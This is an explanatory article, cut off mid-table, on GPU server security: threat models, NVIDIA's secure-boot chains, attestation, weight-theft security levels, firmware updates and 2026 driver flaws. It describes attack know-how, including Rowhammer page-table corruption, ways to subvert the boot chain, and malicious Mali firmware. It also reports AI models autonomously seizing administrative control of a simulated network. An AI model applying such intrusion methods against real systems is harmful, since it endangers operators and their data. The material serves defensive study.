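# GPU firmware and operating-system security, and how to root trust in hardware

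## What runs on a GPU server, and whom it must be protected from

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a processor that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but AI companies now train and run most large models on them. A data-center GPU is also a small computer, with several embedded processors, its own memory, and its own firmware, which is software that runs on those processors below any operating system. GPU security means making sure that this computer and the server around it run only the code they should and release data only to the people who should have it. Most public evidence concerns NVIDIA, whose data-center GPUs outside researchers have studied most closely.

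A GPU server usually combines ordinary CPUs with several GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) examined a typical server with two AMD CPUs and eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory.

### The layers, from the application down

The top layer of software is the application, such as a program that answers chat messages with a language model. Its developers use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, to write the parts that run on the GPU. The application reaches the GPU through the CUDA user-mode driver, a closed-source library with no more rights than the application. That library passes requests to the kernel-mode driver, which runs inside the operating-system kernel. The kernel is the core of the system and has full control over the machine.

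The security of an ordinary GPU server depends mostly on the kernel-mode driver. The driver allocates GPU memory, submits commands and writes the GPU's page tables, which determine the physical memory each program can reach. The GPU's memory-management unit applies those tables to every access, whatever the driver wrote in them. GPUs lack the fixed privilege levels of CPUs, so *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) counts as privileged anyone who has the driver's powers, such as reading or changing any part of GPU memory.

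Cloud operators often add a hypervisor, software that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor can assign a whole GPU to one virtual machine, and the kernel-mode driver then runs inside that virtual machine. Containers are a lighter alternative that isolates programs from one another while they share a single kernel.

The GPU's firmware runs below the driver. On NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks later firmware. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initializes the device and manages its resources, and a security processor named SEC2 verifies and decrypts incoming data and commands. A flash chip holds the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware and settings. Much of this layer is closed to outsiders, so Gu and colleagues had to infer what each processor does by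 intercepting traffic between the driver and the GPU and comparing it with NVIDIA's patents. NVIDIA's own accounts differ on which processor signs identity reports. A 2023 conference talk named the FSP, while the patents named SEC2.

The server's motherboard also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a separate computer with its own memory and network connection. A technician can use the BMC to open a virtual desktop on the main machine, turn the power on or off, and update the firmware of the server and its GPUs, according to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025).

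Data moves between these parts mostly by direct memory access (DMA), in which a device reads and writes the server's main memory without involving the CPU. DMA is fast, but a faulty or hostile device could use it to read memory that belongs to somebody else. The IOMMU, hardware that sits between devices and memory, limits each device to certain regions. The operating system or the hypervisor sets those limits, so they could fail if that software is flawed or compromised.

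### Signatures, and what they prove

Nearly every protection at the lower layers depends on a few cryptographic tools. A hash function reduces a file of any size to a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one bit of the file produces a very different hash, and with a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A digital signature ties a hash to the holder of a private key. The vendor signs the hash of a firmware image with its private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular company or device.

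Certificates form chains because the signer must be vouched for too, and a chain has to end in a key that the checker accepts without further proof. Hardware makers anchor the chain in the chip itself by burning keys, or hashes of keys, into fuses that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. Each H100 has a unique identity key of this kind, and according to Gu and colleagues only SEC2 can read it.

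A valid signature proves that the holder of the private key approved those exact bytes, but not that the code is good. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a GPU with secure boot will always run authenticated and uncorrupted firmware. That can be true even when the firmware has a serious flaw. The flawed version keeps its valid signature after the vendor ships a repair, so an attacker may try to reinstall it. An attacker who steals the private key can sign any firmware.

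Four mechanisms build on these tools, and vendor documents often mention them together. With secure boot, each start-up stage runs the next only if the next stage's signature is valid. Measured boot records a hash of each stage as it loads, so that someone can check later what ran, but it doesn't block any code. Attestation sends such a record, signed with a key that only the device holds, to a remote party, which compares it with the vendor's list of expected hashes. Memory encryption keeps the contents of memory unreadable to anyone outside a protected area, but doesn't control which code runs.

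A server can have any one of these without the others. If it has only secure boot, it starts genuine firmware, but its administrator can still read everything in memory. If it has only memory encryption, the data may be safe from the administrator, but a remote customer has no evidence that the encryption is on or that the machine is real hardware rather than a simulation. Even if a machine passes attestation, an attacker can compromise it an hour later through a bug in the software whose hash was correct.

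### What an attacker could want

The most discussed target is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that encode what the model can do. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids that expense. To use them, the thief needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may themselves reveal, and computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at the time. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, which helps the defender because copying them out unnoticed is harder than stealing an idea.

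User data passes through the same memory. Prompts and documents may include patient records or trade secrets, and they are unencrypted while the GPU processes them.

Correct outputs can matter as much as secrecy. Lin and colleagues altered a single branch instruction in the GPU code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's linear-algebra library, and the accuracy of models that had scored up to 80% fell to 0%. The attack left the weights unchanged, so checking only the weights would not have detected it.

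### The attackers, in rising order of power

A tenant who rents GPU time and runs CUDA code starts with the fewest rights of anyone on the machine. Page tables confine that code to its own memory, but hardware flaws can remove that confinement. Lin and colleagues used Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory by repeatedly activating neighboring rows, to corrupt their own page tables on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some clouds also rent out. This gave them access to all of the GPU's memory, and they then took control of the whole server, even with the IOMMU switched on. The attack needed a GPU with GDDR6 memory and error correction turned off, and two cloud providers rented out such GPUs with it off by default. Lin and colleagues did not attack server GPUs that use high-bandwidth memory, on which nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer when they wrote.

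Someone with root, the administrator account of the host's operating system, does not need to exploit a security flaw. They can already replace drivers, read main memory, write new firmware to the GPU's flash and move a GPU from one virtual machine to another. This person may be an employee, a contractor or an intruder with stolen credentials, and the operating system gives all three the same privileges.

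The cloud operator has root on every host and runs the hypervisors, the network, the storage and the system that installs software. The operator can watch a customer across machines for months and alter the logs that would show this surveillance.

The BMC operates below the operating system and has its own firmware, so reinstalling the host does not remove an intruder from it. Operators normally run these controllers themselves, so the BMC gives them little power they don't already have. The danger is that an outsider gains control of it, which Nertney and Mandakolathur say could have catastrophic effects.

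A supply-chain attacker changes a chip, a board or a piece of firmware before the buyer first switches the server on. Every later check then relies on compromised hardware or firmware. An attacker inside the vendor could even have malicious firmware signed with the vendor's genuine key.

The last threat is physical access, which covers attacks of widely varying difficulty. An interposer, a small board that sits between a component and its socket, records the traffic passing through. Opening the chip's package to probe the wires inside takes a laboratory and may well destroy the chip. NVIDIA's white paper promises protection against interposers on the memory and PCIe connections (PCIe is the standard link between a CPU and a GPU) and excludes only what it calls sophisticated physical attacks, though it is fairly vague about which attacks those are. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart,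 Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that drafts security requirements for AI companies, states that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which is too broad a claim in NVIDIA's case.

This order is rough. It ranks positions, and a well-funded tenant may do more harm than a careless thief in the server room.

### Three parties who cannot trust one another

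On rented hardware, the model, the machine and the data often have different owners. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes what each owner fears. The model owner fears that the machine's operator will copy the weights. The operator fears that malicious code in the customer's software will attack the host. The data owner fears both the operator, who could look at the data during processing, and the model owner, who could keep or misuse it.

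Suppose a hospital sends patient records to a model that a startup runs on a cloud provider's ordinary GPU server. The startup protects the model as far as software allows, encrypting the weights on disk and in transit and running its program under a user account that no other customer can use. But to answer a question, the program has to decrypt the weights and the patient's record into main memory, and the driver then copies both into GPU memory. Gu and colleagues note that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while the GPU computes.

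An administrator with root access at the cloud provider can read the startup's data in GPU memory without the startup's password or decryption key. The kernel-mode driver can read any GPU memory, and root access lets the administrator choose which driver the kernel loads. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel modules, and researchers routinely modify them. Lin and colleagues, for example, patched theirs to print the location of the GPU's page tables.

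Operating-system permissions cannot prevent this, because the kernel enforces file permissions, user accounts and container boundaries, and the administrator controls the kernel. The provider can reduce the number of people with root, require two of them to approve each session and send the logs to a machine that none of them can alter. These measures will deter or expose many insiders, but they all depend on the provider, whom the startup and the hospital did not want to have to trust.

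Hardware can close the gap by taking over enforcement from the kernel. In a confidential virtual machine, the CPU encrypts the machine's memory with a key that the host cannot read. GPU confidential computing extends this protection by encrypting traffic to the GPU and blocking the host from the GPU's memory. The startup can then withhold the decryption key until attestation shows that these protections are on. NVIDIA states that they do not cover flaws in the application, insecure network connections and storage outside the protected area, or an operator who stops the machine. The hospital also still has reason to worry about the startup, unless it can check what the startup's software does with its records. All three parties now depend on the chip makers, whom none of them can inspect.

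### How much protection is enough

A company that runs its own small model may reasonably accept the risk of a curious administrator. To help developers of frontier models decide which risks to accept, RAND interviewed 32 experts, catalogued 38 ways of stealing model weights, and defined five cumulative security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on the attacker each should stop. The table lists measures relevant to a GPU server at each level. The measures for SL1 to SL4 are RAND's, and the SL5 entry comes from the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues.

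| Level | Attacker it should stop | Measures relevant to a GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Encryption in transit; keys in a key-management system |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through interfaces that hinder copying; frequent comparison with a known-good configuration |
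| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Confidential computing "when available"; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Accelerators that can shut out the host by themselves; encrypted links between accelerators; tamper protection |

The cloud administrator in the example is an insider and so belongs to SL3, but confidential computing first appears at SL4. RAND's SL3 measures against insiders are mostly organizational: fewer people with access, narrower interfaces, and two independent layers of security. These measures suit a company that guards weights on its own machines, but they do less for a model owner who uses someone else's hardware and cannot see how the operator manages its staff. According to the policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025),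 no company met even SL3 in mid-2025.

In May 2024, OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* called for six security measures, including trusted computing for AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, the idea is that customers should be able to verify a GPU cryptographically and that model weights should stay encrypted until they are loaded onto it. Parts of this already existed, since NVIDIA had released the general-access edition of its white paper on confidential computing for Hopper GPUs that February.

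Progress since then has been uneven. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design for confidential inference (running a trained model inside protected hardware). It covers accelerators that have their own protection and those that don't, which it connects to a protected area on the CPU. Apple, Google and Meta now run similar services, according to the forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, which adds that users must still trust the hardware manufacturer and the systems that monitor for abuse. OpenAI's hardware chief, Richard Ho, has renewed the request for secure execution paths in CPUs and accelerators and also wants kill switches in AI clusters, according to TechRadar's *The models are really devious*.

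The SL5 draft of March 2026 has the most demanding list. It assumes an adversary with about 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and aims for AI companies to be able to withstand such an adversary by 2028 or 2029. It finds that NVIDIA's Blackwell falls short because its memory isolation and code verification depend on the CPU's protected environment and fail if that environment does. Buyers cannot add the missing features later, and vendors need years to develop new ones, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to press their vendors while the next chips are still being designed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level scheme beyond weights to the methods behind the models, and counts 44 ways to steal those methods.

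### The falling price of an intrusion

All of these levels rest on estimates of what attackers can do, and RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result that bears on those estimates. AISI had built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with separate corporate, management and research sections, strong security settings and no deliberately planted way in. Models had to gain administrative control of the research section's Windows systems. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the counts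 as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

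The test favored the attacker in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the simulated computers, but no person or AI system watched for intruders and responded, and a Windows feature that shields credentials was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services directly, though it did not give them a login. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

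Zero Energy was an office network, not a GPU cluster, and the models attacked no GPU firmware. But they gained administrative control, which is all an attacker needs to read the weights on an ordinary GPU server. Operators therefore have a weaker case for leaving out hardware protection on the grounds that few people could ever become root on their hosts. That case may soon weaken further, because Haigh expects openly downloadable models to reach comparable skill during 2027. Help Net Security reports that he advised organizations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

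## Checking how the GPU boots

An intruder who becomes root on a GPU server can write to the GPU's flash chip and replace the firmware files that the driver loads from disk. Signature checks in the GPU's boot sequence determine whether it runs the altered code. The sequence starts with read-only code fixed at manufacture. NVIDIA redesigned the sequence between the Ampere generation (which includes the A100) and the Hopper generation (which includes the H100), so anyone responsible for a mixed fleet needs to understand both versions.

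Much of what is publicly known about how the GPU boots comes from nova-core, an open-source Linux kernel driver for NVIDIA GPUs that NVIDIA engineers contribute to. Its code and documentation show what a driver has to send the GPU at start-up, but only part of what the GPU's closed firmware does in response.

### The Ampere sequence

Ampere GPUs contain several small microcontrollers that NVIDIA calls Falcons, including the GSP and SEC2. According to *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, a page of the Linux kernel documentation, Falcon code runs at one of three security levels. Heavy-secure code can reach almost everything on the chip, and the hardware verifies its signature before running it. Light-secure and non-secure code have fewer privileges, and normally only heavy-secure code can load them. The server's CPU can give a Falcon a heavy-secure program, but it typically can't start a light-secure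 one by itself.

The GPU starts booting before the driver loads. After a reset, a heavy-secure program from the VBIOS called FWSEC runs on the GSP. *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, another page of the kernel documentation, explains that the program verifies firmware and loads it onto the GPU's other microcontrollers. One of these, the power management unit, receives the code that initializes the device. FWSEC then scrubs the GPU's memory to prepare it for error correction. Once the driver has loaded, it runs FWSEC again to set aside a protected region of memory for power-management data. From then on, only heavy-secure code can access that region.

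The driver then starts the GPU's main control firmware:

1. The driver loads a program called Booter into SEC2.
2. SEC2's boot ROM verifies Booter's signature and runs it in heavy-secure mode.
3. Booter verifies GSP-RM and starts it on the GSP in light-secure mode.

The security levels complicate a later step, loading SEC2's own small operating system. The CPU can't load this light-secure code, and neither can GSP-RM, which is only light-secure itself. The GSP therefore pauses GSP-RM, runs a heavy-secure program that loads SEC2's operating system, and then resumes GSP-RM. Each handover like this adds privileged code that could contain a mistake.

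The documentation's examples come from the GA102, an Ampere chip used mainly in graphics cards. The A100 uses a different chip, so the details may differ.

### The Hopper and Blackwell sequence

On Hopper, a single request to the FSP replaces most of these steps. The FSP starts from its own ROM as soon as the GPU has power, without waiting for the server's CPU. According to *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, also in the kernel documentation, it has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads. Gu and colleagues traced what happens next on an H100:

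1. The driver takes two images from its own package: the first mutable code (FMC) and GSP-RM. It places both in ordinary main memory and calculates how much GPU memory the firmware will need.
2. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the FMC and the data needed to authenticate it.
3. The FSP copies the FMC and verifies its signature.
4. The FMC starts, reserves GPU memory, copies GSP-RM into it and verifies GSP-RM there.
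5. The FMC points the GSP at the first instruction of GSP-RM.

"First mutable code" (FMC) is the first code to run on the GSP that NVIDIA can replace after manufacture, since everything that runs earlier is in ROM. The kernel documentation instead expands FMC as "Falcon Microcontroller".

The FSP copies the firmware image out of main memory before verifying it, so it verifies the same bytes that will run. If it verified the image in main memory and copied it afterward, an intruder with root on the host could swap the image between the two steps, since root can rewrite main memory at any moment. Nertney and Mandakolathur add that hardware prevents changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

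The GSP-RM firmware ships with the driver and isn't stored in the GPU's flash, so the host supplies it each time the GPU starts. An audit that inspects only the flash would miss it.

### The Chain of Trust message

The kernel documentation calls the driver's request to the FSP a Chain of Trust message. It contains:

- the address of the FMC image in main memory
- a SHA-384 hash, which is 48 bytes long
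- an RSA public key and an RSA signature, each up to 384 bytes (3,072 bits)
- the position and size of the protected memory region for the GPU's runtime services
- the address of the boot arguments, a block of settings that the driver prepares for the GSP

An RSA public key consists of a large number *n* and an exponent *e*. To check a signature *s*, the verifier computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and tests whether the result encodes the hash of the image. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid *s* without the private key.

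This check alone would not stop an intruder. In the Linux kernel's driver code (2026), the hash, the public key and the signature all come from the same file as the image. The driver checks that their lengths are acceptable and copies them into the message. An intruder could sign a malicious image with a new key pair and put the image, hash, public key and signature into one file. The hash would match the image and the signature would match the key. The FSP can reject this file only if it compares the supplied key with a reference that the intruder cannot change, such as a hash of NVIDIA's key stored in the chip's fuses or ROM.

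Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, has a documented anchor of this kind. According to CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes it, Caliptra's ROM hashes the public keys that arrive with the firmware and compares the result with a hash in the fuses. If the hashes differ, the boot fails. The chip needs to store only a short hash because the much longer keys can travel with the firmware.

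NVIDIA documents a similar check for Orin and Thor, its chips for robots and vehicles. According to NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept*, the early boot settings must have a signature that matches an included public key, and the chip also validates that key's hash. These requirements apply only to production boards whose maker has set the security fuse.

NVIDIA has disclosed less about its data-center GPUs. Secure boot as Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it requires an anchor. But the fused key they mention is the GPU's identity key, and they do not explain where the chip keeps its reference for the signing key. The kernel documentation describes the FSP's check only as a comparison with the key and hash that the driver provides. An anchor very probably exists, but buyers have to trust NVIDIA that it does.

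### The external root of trust

Some boards carry a second chip that checks the FSP's firmware before the FSP does. Gu and colleagues identify it as the CEC1736, a Microchip controller. The clearest explanation of its purpose is in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* There, someone whom Gu and colleagues identify as an NVIDIA engineer gave the order of trust as the external chip "if present", then the FSP, the GSP and SEC2.

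The external chip starts first and authenticates the FSP's firmware, which the FSP's boot ROM then authenticates again. When the user asked why NVIDIA had added another chip if the FSP could do the job alone, the engineer replied that the external chip owns the flash and controls updates to it, so it makes sense for that chip to read and authenticate its contents too. The chip can also report on itself and the flash through a channel that bypasses the host's operating system.

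The double check helps most if one checker has a flaw. Nobody can patch a bug in the FSP's ROM, but the external chip could still reject a malicious image in the flash. The double check helps less against a stolen signing key, because a forged image could pass both checks if both accept that key. The external chip does not protect GSP-RM, which comes from the host's disk. The engineer mentioned the chip only with the qualifier "if present", so buyers should ask whether their boards have it.

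### Settings outside the firmware image

A GPU can run genuine firmware in an unsafe configuration. The FSP has an interface called Product Reconfiguration Control that lets software read and change the GPU's settings without a firmware update. These settings, which the kernel documentation calls "knobs", include error correction, confidential computing, the connections between GPUs, and the mode in which several virtual machines share one GPU.

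Each knob has an active value, which applies now, and a persistent value, which the GPU stores and applies at later boots. A GPU may have error correction on now but lose it at the next restart, so anyone checking a machine should read both values.

Changing a setting doesn't alter the firmware or invalidate its signature, so secure boot doesn't block it. For example, the Rowhammer attack on the RTX A6000 needed error correction to be off but didn't need modified firmware. The host or the BMC can choose the GPU's confidential-computing mode for the next boot, according to the conference talk *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023). The change takes effect only after a reset, and the GPU's attestation report records the mode. The report also covers factory fuse settings, including whether debugging is possible and which firmware NVIDIA has revoked.

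### Where the accounts of FSP and SEC2 conflict

An NVIDIA developer's note for the Linux driver, *gpu: nova-core: clarify the GPU firmware boot steps* (2026), states that Turing, Ampere and Ada GPUs boot with SEC2, while on Hopper, Blackwell and later GPUs "there is no SEC2". However, Gu and colleagues observed SEC2 verifying and decrypting data on an H100, which is a Hopper GPU. Both statements can be true if the note refers only to starting the GSP, which is its subject.

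The note is still too broad for Blackwell, because knowing that a GPU belongs to that generation isn't enough to tell which processor starts its GSP. Gu and colleagues found code in NVIDIA's driver that can start the GSP through SEC2 from Blackwell on. Error logs in a forum thread about NVIDIA's small desktop AI computer, *DGX Spark GB10*, fit this finding, since the driver on that Blackwell machine timed out waiting for a "SEC2 secure boot partition". But *gpu: nova-core: correct FRTS vidmem offset calculation* shows that nova-core's code for another Blackwell chip, the GB202, uses the FSP and a second version of the Chain of Trust message.

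Accounts also differ on which component verifies GSP-RM. Gu and colleagues name the FSP in their overview but the FMC in their detailed account. The FMC is more likely, since the kernel documentation also names it. The NVIDIA engineer on the forum said that part of the GSP signs the GPU's identity reports, which makes it a third candidate for that task, alongside the FSP and SEC2.

Gu and colleagues argue that how the FSP and SEC2 divide the work makes no difference to security, because both are inside the part of the chip that customers must trust anyway. That is reasonable for a customer, but an operator has more reason to care about the division, because a flaw in one processor's firmware affects only the GPUs that depend on it.

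The division also matters when a boot fails. The owners in the DGX Spark thread could see their GPUs on the PCIe bus and load the driver, but the driver reported no usable device. One owner reinstalled the system and its firmware without success, and NVIDIA advised requesting a return. The messages recorded timeouts but did not show whether a component had broken or a check had rejected the firmware.

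### One altered byte

Suppose an intruder with root on an H100 server changes one byte of GSP-RM in the driver's firmware files. At the next start, the driver copies the altered image into main memory without detecting the change. The FSP verifies the FMC, which the intruder has not touched, and lets it run. The FMC then copies GSP-RM into GPU memory and checks its signature. The altered image no longer matches the signature, so the FMC does not start GSP-RM. On an Ampere GPU, Booter would detect the same change.

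The intruder might try to remove the check by altering the code that performs it. That only moves the problem down one stage:

| Altered code | What rejects it on Ampere | What rejects it on Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| GSP-RM | Booter | The FMC |
| The code that checks GSP-RM | SEC2's boot ROM | The FSP |
| The FSP's own firmware | Not applicable | The FSP's boot ROM, and the external chip if the board has one |

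The checks start from code in read-only memory, which an intruder cannot rewrite with software. The intruder can disable the GPU by corrupting its firmware, but cannot make the GPU run the altered code unless one of the checks has a flaw.

However, an older signed copy of GSP-RM would still pass the signature check unless the GPU enforced a minimum version (rollback protection). The intruder would only have to install an old driver package, which includes the old firmware.

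The current version would also pass if it contained a flaw that nobody had reported. An intruder could look for one in how the boot process handles data from the host. The FMC is signed, but it reads memory sizes that the driver calculated, and the driver runs on a host that the intruder controls. If the FMC failed to reject an impossible size, the intruder might be able to corrupt the FMC's memory without changing any signed code. This example is hypothetical, but firmware that accepts data from an untrusted host has to check all of it correctly.

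The intruder could alter the kernel-mode driver instead of the firmware. The GPU's boot sequence does not check the driver, which is part of the host's operating system.

### Past failures of NVIDIA's signing

In February 2022, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network, and it later leaked two of the company's code-signing certificates and their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to make malware look like NVIDIA software. The certificates were for Windows programs, so the leak did not let anyone forge GPU firmware. But it showed that a major chip maker can have its signing keys stolen and that an expiry date is useless if the verifier ignores it. A GPU's boot ROM would need some other way to reject a stolen key. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list firmware revocation among Hopper's features,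 but revocation protects a GPU only after NVIDIA learns of the theft and the update reaches that GPU.

In August 2023, hobbyists released two tools, OMGVflash and NVflashk, that got around NVIDIA's restrictions on which VBIOS an owner could write to a consumer graphics card. Owners wanted them mainly to raise power limits or to install the VBIOS of a different card. The tools illustrate why checking firmware only when it is written is not enough. Once someone finds another way to write to the flash, only a check at every boot can stop the GPU from running the firmware they wrote. Neither tool breaks the FSP on data-center GPUs.

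### What happens when a GPU does not check its firmware

GPU makers differ in how strictly they control firmware. On AMD GPUs, a dedicated security processor validates firmware and loads it onto the other processors. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) notes that AMD publishes documentation for the controller that schedules work on its GPUs but does not allow the controller to run modified firmware.

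Lu and colleagues mainly targeted Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones and small computers. A microcontroller in each GPU schedules its work and allocates its resources, using firmware supplied by the operating system's kernel. The researchers changed that firmware so that it wrote a recognizable number to ordinary memory when the GPU reset. The number appeared, which showed that nothing had verified the firmware. They also succeeded in having the firmware write the number to memory that a trusted execution environment was supposed to protect.

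The researchers used these two results to build an attack. An attacker who controls the kernel loads malicious firmware and waits until a protected program decrypts its data for the GPU. The microcontroller then reads the data directly from protected memory. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025), which proposes a defense, gives a leak rate of more than 40 MB per second. At that rate, a 4 GB model would leak in under two minutes. The attacker can also change an AI model's results while the device appears to work normally.

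These protected environments, such as StrongBox and CAGE, are research designs that try to trust as little code as possible. They encrypt data on its way through the driver and block access to it after decryption, but they treat the GPU's microcontroller as part of the GPU and don't check its firmware. Lu and colleagues describe a dilemma in fixing this. The firmware-related code is about 60,000 lines, compared with about 5,000 for the entire protected environment, so moving it inside would undo much of the benefit of a small design. But auditing the firmware is also difficult, because it is closed source and device makers receive it under confidentiality agreements. Some device makers post it on GitHub, where a fake copy could deceive a developer.

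Hasan's proposal leaves the driver outside the protected environment and adds a check in the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm processor. The driver passes a signed bundle to the monitor, which hashes the firmware with SHA-256, verifies the signature with a key stored on the device, and compares the version with the last one it accepted. If these checks pass, the monitor writes the firmware to the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory against changes.

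In Hasan's tests, the defense blocked all 50 attempts to load tampered firmware and all 50 attempts to load an old version. Without it, every attempt succeeded. Verification took 1.34 milliseconds on average and locking took another 0.22, a small delay for a GPU that typically needs more than 100 milliseconds to start.

These tests ran entirely in software, in a Google Colab notebook that simulated the processor's privilege levels and kept the version counter in an ordinary file. They show that the signature and version checks work as programmed, but not that a real Mali GPU can lock its firmware memory as the design requires. Hasan acknowledges that the strongest protection against swapping firmware after verification depends on hardware write protection. The version rule also needs correcting. As published, it accepts only firmware with a higher version number than the last accepted, so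 a device that restarted with the same firmware would reject it.

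## Updating GPU firmware and drivers across a fleet

Signature checks keep altered firmware off a GPU, but they do not fix flaws in genuine firmware. Only a newer version can do that, and an operator with thousands of GPUs has to install it while keeping most of them running. The update method depends on where each piece of firmware is stored.

### Two routes to the GPU

The driver includes GSP-RM, so installing a new driver and restarting the GPU updates GSP-RM, along with the FMC on Hopper. GPUs from the Turing generation onward use GSP-RM by default, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, and the nvidia-smi command shows its version.

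The VBIOS, the FSP's firmware and the firmware of the external root of trust are stored in flash memory, and installing a new driver doesn't change them. An update tool has to rewrite the flash, either from the host's operating system or "out of band", meaning through the BMC. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* allows both routes for that model, one of NVIDIA's own eight-GPU servers. For servers built around its Grace CPUs, NVIDIA lists only the out-of-band route for the GPU. Relying on that route reduces the role of the host's root account in updates but makes control of the BMC more valuable.

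New firmware doesn't take effect when the tool writes it. The last three rows of this table follow the DGX B300 guide:

| Firmware | Where it sits | What activates a new version |
|---|---|---|
| GSP-RM and the FMC | Driver package on the host's disk | Restarting the GPU with the new driver |
| GPU-tray firmware, such as the VBIOS | Flash | Cold reset of the server |
| External root of trust | Flash | Disconnecting and reconnecting the power supplies |
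| BMC | Flash | Reset of the BMC |

Out-of-band updates rely on two standards, Redfish and PLDM. Redfish is a web interface for managing servers, which the BMC provides over its own network connection. PLDM defines how to package firmware and transfer it to a device. *Upgrading BlueField Software Components Using PLDM* explains that the BMC typically makes this transfer for NVIDIA's network processors. NVIDIA's nvfwupd command-line tool sends a signed PLDM package to the BMC through Redfish. It also works on HGX systems, in which another manufacturer builds a server around NVIDIA's GPU board.

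Rack-scale systems have more parts to update. NVIDIA lists ten packages for the DGX GB200, which cover the compute trays' management controllers, the network cards, the switch trays and the power shelves. Other manufacturers publish their own procedures. Lenovo's procedure for the compute trays of a GB300 NVL72 rack is to upload firmware through Redfish and check the version after each upload.

### What there was to patch in 2026

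NVIDIA published bulletins on driver flaws in January, May and September 2026. Each flaw gets a public identifier, called a CVE number, and a severity score from 0 to 10.

TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* counts 14 flaws in the May bulletin, while Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) counts 15. Reports also differ on whether the highest severity score is 8.8 or 7.8. NVIDIA's entry in the public register, MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), supports 8.8. A list from the UAE Cyber Security Council gives 7.8 as the score for a different flaw, CVE-2026-24190.

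CVE-2026-24187 is a use-after-free flaw in the Linux driver, meaning that the driver keeps using memory after releasing it. An attacker with only an ordinary account on the machine may be able to take over the driver by filling that memory with their own data. The fix is in driver versions 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01, one for each of three supported branches. When the register published the entry, the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation.

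Cybersecurity Help rates every flaw in the May bulletin as low and lists local access as the way to exploit them. That rating may suit an office computer with one user, but every customer who runs code on a rented GPU server has local access, so NVIDIA's score is the better guide there. Local access is also a risk on isolated networks. In the forum post *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, someone responsible for servers on a financial customer's closed network asked whether they had to patch. Isolation keeps out attackers on the internet, but it doesn't stop an employee with an account or malicious code inside a downloaded model package. The person had first asked Dell, which made the servers, and Dell had referred them to NVIDIA. Operators should establish in advance who supplies patches and advice.

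The bulletin of September 30 was about eight times as long. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) counts 114 flaws, 98 of them in the display driver (the standard GPU driver, which data-center GPUs also use). DonanımHaber's *Nvidia'dan eski ekran kartlarına kritik güncelleme* gives the severity of all 114. Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives the severity of the flaws in NVIDIA's vGPU software, which lets several virtual machines share a GPU:

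| Software | Critical | High | Medium | Total |
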